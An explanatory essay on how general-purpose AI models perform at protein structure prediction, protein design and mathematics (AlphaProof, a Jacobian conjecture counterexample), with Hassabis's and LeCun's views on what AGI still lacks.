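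Dream-Folding-Bench, the December 2026 test, forbids the use of other neural networks, so a model cannot run AlphaFold. Zheng and colleagues gave 12 coding agents (language models that can write and run programs) from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic a fixed amount of time to predict the CASP16 proteins. The best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT of 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it could not.

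A score like the first usually means that the overall fold is right, while one like the second is little better than random. The agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins with a close relative of known structure. When a search found no relative, they scored less than half as high as AlphaFold 3. This suggests that they were mostly copying and adjusting known structures, as human modellers did before 2018. Nobody had trained the agents specifically for this skill, but it doesn't replace what AlphaFold learned.

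The agents also had no reliable way to tell whether an attempt was good. When the researchers used Rosetta's energy formula or a traditional model of the forces between atoms to pick the better of two attempts by the same agent, they did barely better than chance. Rosetta had done much better in Roney and Ovchinnikov's test, but there it ranked thousands of structures that ranged from very bad to nearly right. Two attempts by one agent are probably more alike. AlphaZero could improve because its search evaluated moves better than its network did alone, but the agents had no comparable way to evaluate structures.

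Zheng and colleagues conclude that people have "totally underestimated" coding agents. They have a point, since language models are not built to predict structures. But the test bans neural networks, whereas in real work a scientist would run AlphaFold first.

### Designing new proteins

A protein designer starts with what a protein should do, such as attach to a particular target, then looks for a shape and a sequence that will do it. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general-purpose models can do much of this with reasoning and ordinary code. In one case, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), the model first proposed how a small protein and its target might interact, then wrote programs to explore shapes and amino acids that would support this interaction.

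The company Onava made and tested 322 designs for five targets and detected binding in 35 (10.9%). Every target had at least one success, but one target accounted for 18 of the 35 and another for only one. A small protein with a random sequence would almost never bind to a chosen target, so 10.9% is far better than chance. RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reached 19% in its original paper. The two figures come from separate experiments, so they are only roughly comparable.

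GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of these proteins, then specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to send to the laboratory. Onava's tests therefore measure the models' combined work, and some of the credit belongs to the specialised models.

In a second round, GPT-6 models wrote new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), and 128 of 182 (70 per cent) bound to their target. That rate is much higher, but the task was also easier because it began from proteins already known to bind.

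The general models sometimes beat specialised ones on computer tests. In MotifBench, which tests designing a protein around a given structural feature, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded, compared with 27.8% from RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. At fitting small molecules into proteins, GPT-6.2 scored 93% and the specialised program DiffDock-L scored 50%, according to the Japanese news site oaoage (2026). OpenAI warns that the models may have memorised parts of some benchmarks. This is a particular worry for small molecules, because AlphaFold 3 and similar programs get much of their accuracy at this task from familiar examples. OpenAI also says its models are weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence, which is consistent with the Dream-Folding-Bench results.

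Anthropic had reported a related experiment in August. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026), two Claude models produced 1,320 candidate designs for 15 targets, and two outside laboratories tested them. Claude found binders for 14 of the 15. It chose where on each target the binders should attach, then installed and ran existing design and structure-prediction programs. These results are good evidence that a general model can run a scientific project with little help, but weaker evidence about its own judgement of proteins, because it relied on those programs to design the binders and predict their structures.

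### Whether a narrow skill spreads

AlphaZero used separate networks for chess and Go, so training on one game could not improve play at the other. A general-purpose model uses the same weights for every task, so training it on one might improve its performance on others. *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with about nine billion weights.

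They trained it on questions about 1,000 proteins, such as whether residues 23 and 147 touch. A program worked out the right answers from known structures, and the training also rewarded accurate 3D geometry. They then removed everything connected with proteins and gave the model ten tests of other abilities, including chemistry, spatial puzzles and reasoning about networks of linked points. Its average score rose from 45.09% to 48.33%, and it improved on all ten. The largest gain, 6.8 points, was on the harder network questions.

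Some of that gain might have come from practice at answering questions in a certain format. To check, Liu and colleagues trained copies of the model on the same questions with false answers. The average rose by 0.9 points when the answers came from a random shape that the model never saw, and did not rise when they came from the wrong proteins or when the model only had to copy answers. Training on the correct answers alone, without the 3D geometry, raised the average by 3.2 points, so most of the benefit came from learning about real structures.

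A gain of three points is small, and another language model, Gemma 4, did not benefit at all. Still, the experiment suggests that learning one task can make an already general system slightly better at others, although skill at one task does not make a system general.

The line between general-purpose and specialised systems is also becoming less clear. Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, taught a chat model to predict protein structures about as accurately as SimpleFold, a specialised program of a comparable type. The model can then describe in words what a protein does. By altering its internal representation of the fold, the researchers found that the model relies on this representation to predict the protein's function.

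### AlphaProof and the AlphaZero method in mathematics

Mathematics meets the same conditions as Go once a computer can check the proofs. Lean is a language for writing proofs in which a program verifies every step. DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024 and described it in the journal *Nature* in 2025. The system treats proving a statement in Lean as a one-player game. The position is what remains to be proved, a move is a step of the proof, and the player wins when nothing remains to be proved.

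A proof that the square of an even number n is even can take two moves. The first writes n as 2k, which leaves (2k)² to be shown even. The second rewrites (2k)² as 2 × (2k²), which is twice a whole number, and this completes the proof. Lean would immediately reject an invalid move. Harder theorems have a great many possible moves at every step, so AlphaProof uses a neural network to suggest promising moves and estimate how much of the proof remains, and a tree search to explore those moves. It then trains the network on the proofs that the search finds, much as AlphaZero trained on its own games.

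AlphaZero always had an opponent of its own strength, but mathematics has no such opponent, so DeepMind needed a supply of problems of varying difficulty. It used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into some 80 million statements in Lean, with many versions of each problem. Translation errors did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. For very hard problems, the system also generated variations and trained on those before trying again.

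At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, after people translated the problems into Lean. AlphaGeometry 2, a companion system for geometry, solved a fourth, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while the contestants had nine hours in all.

AlphaProof's network first learned from mathematical texts and human-written proofs, whereas AlphaZero had started from nothing. AlphaProof is also still a narrow system and cannot read a problem until someone translates it into Lean. The experimental models that reached gold level a year later were general-purpose and worked in ordinary language.

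### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

In 2026, general-purpose models began to settle questions that mathematicians had not been able to answer. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. It concerns maps, which are rules that move each point to a new place, when the formulas for the new coordinates are polynomials. A simple example in two dimensions is

F(x, y) = (x + y², y).

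The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or squashes the area around each point. To calculate it, take the rate at which each of the two outputs changes with x and with y, and multiply these rates crosswise. For F it is

1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1.

The determinant is 1 everywhere, so F never squashes a region flat. The polynomial map G(u, v) = (u − v², v) undoes F. The conjecture was that, in any number of dimensions, if a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number at every point, then some polynomial map reverses it.

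A nonzero determinant guarantees that points very close together end up in different places. Two points that are far apart might still land on the same spot, and then no map could undo the move, because it would have to send that spot back to both. Refuting the conjecture therefore required a formula with a constant, nonzero determinant that sends two different points to the same place. For more than eighty years, nobody found one or proved that none existed.

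By July 2026, work with Fable, Anthropic's general-purpose model, had produced a counterexample that disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions but does not settle the two-dimensional case. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that month that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it.

This result bears more directly on the claim that machine learning only matches patterns than any victory at Go. AlphaZero learned chess by playing millions of practice games, whereas Fable had no way to practise refuting the Jacobian conjecture. Nor could it have copied the answer, since nobody had one. It may well have combined ideas from published work, as mathematicians do, but it still had to work out their consequences in a new case to find a formula that has the required determinant and is not reversible.

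The result is also evidence against the human-ceiling claim, since Fable learned largely from human writing and still got further on this problem than people had. Its quality is easier to judge than a Go move's, because anyone can check the counterexample by multiplying out polynomials.

However, Keller's question shared one of the conditions that helped AlphaZero, because it was fixed and precisely stated, and a computer could confirm the answer. Marcus's question about freeing a rope from the spokes of a bicycle can't be checked this way, and a counterexample in algebra doesn't show that models can answer such questions. A single success also doesn't show how often these models fail on problems of similar difficulty.

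### What Hassabis and LeCun think is missing

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis told The Wall Street Journal that he expected AGI in two to three years, down from three to five at the start of the year and five to ten before that. Cheng (2026), who summarised the interview for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that Hassabis regards rising scores on fixed tests as progress on narrow tasks, and thinks AGI needs the full range of human mental abilities, above all original thought.

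In February, Hassabis had proposed a test for originality. Developers would train a model only on scientific knowledge from before 1901, then see whether it could arrive unaided at what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. As in CASP, the model could not have seen the answers. But far less text survives from before 1901 than current models learn from, so a model might fail only because it had too little training data. A model that passed would have shown originality in physics, but not the full range of abilities that Hassabis also requires.

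Others think AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said that humanity had entered the age of AGI. The scheme of Morris and colleagues could in principle settle the question, but no one has a test broad enough to apply it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on that scheme, finds that existing benchmarks miss parts of human cognition and lack reliable comparisons with human performance.

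Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, objects to the term itself. In *Learning Abstractions*, an interview with James Manyika from early 2026, he says human intelligence is "very specialized" too, since a cheap gadget can beat most of us at chess. He has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, but he thinks language models lack some of what that would require.

The first ability LeCun finds lacking is choosing a good abstraction, which means deciding what to ignore. The gas law PV = nRT predicts the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and amount, without the position of every molecule. A language model learns to predict each word of its text, and LeCun argues that this approach fails for video and other measurements of the physical world, where most of the detail is unpredictable.

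He also wants systems to have a world model, which predicts the state of the world after an imagined action. A system with one can plan by searching for actions that lead to its goal. MuZero's dynamics function is a world model in this sense, though only for the game it was trained on. It keeps only the information that helps predict rewards, results and good moves, which is close to the kind of abstraction LeCun has in mind. His proposal is partly to do for the physical world what MuZero did for board games, without a score or a perfect simulator to learn from.

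LeCun's remaining complaint is that developers improve language models by having experts supply good answers, which no one can do for every question. He says a model that seemed brilliant can suddenly look stupid on questions the experts didn't cover. KataGo's trouble with rings is a similar failure in a narrow system. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is evidence against the strongest form of this complaint, since no expert could have supplied that answer. LeCun allows an exception for programs and proofs, because a system can check its own and learn from the result. His complaint is more convincing for questions whose answers no program can check.
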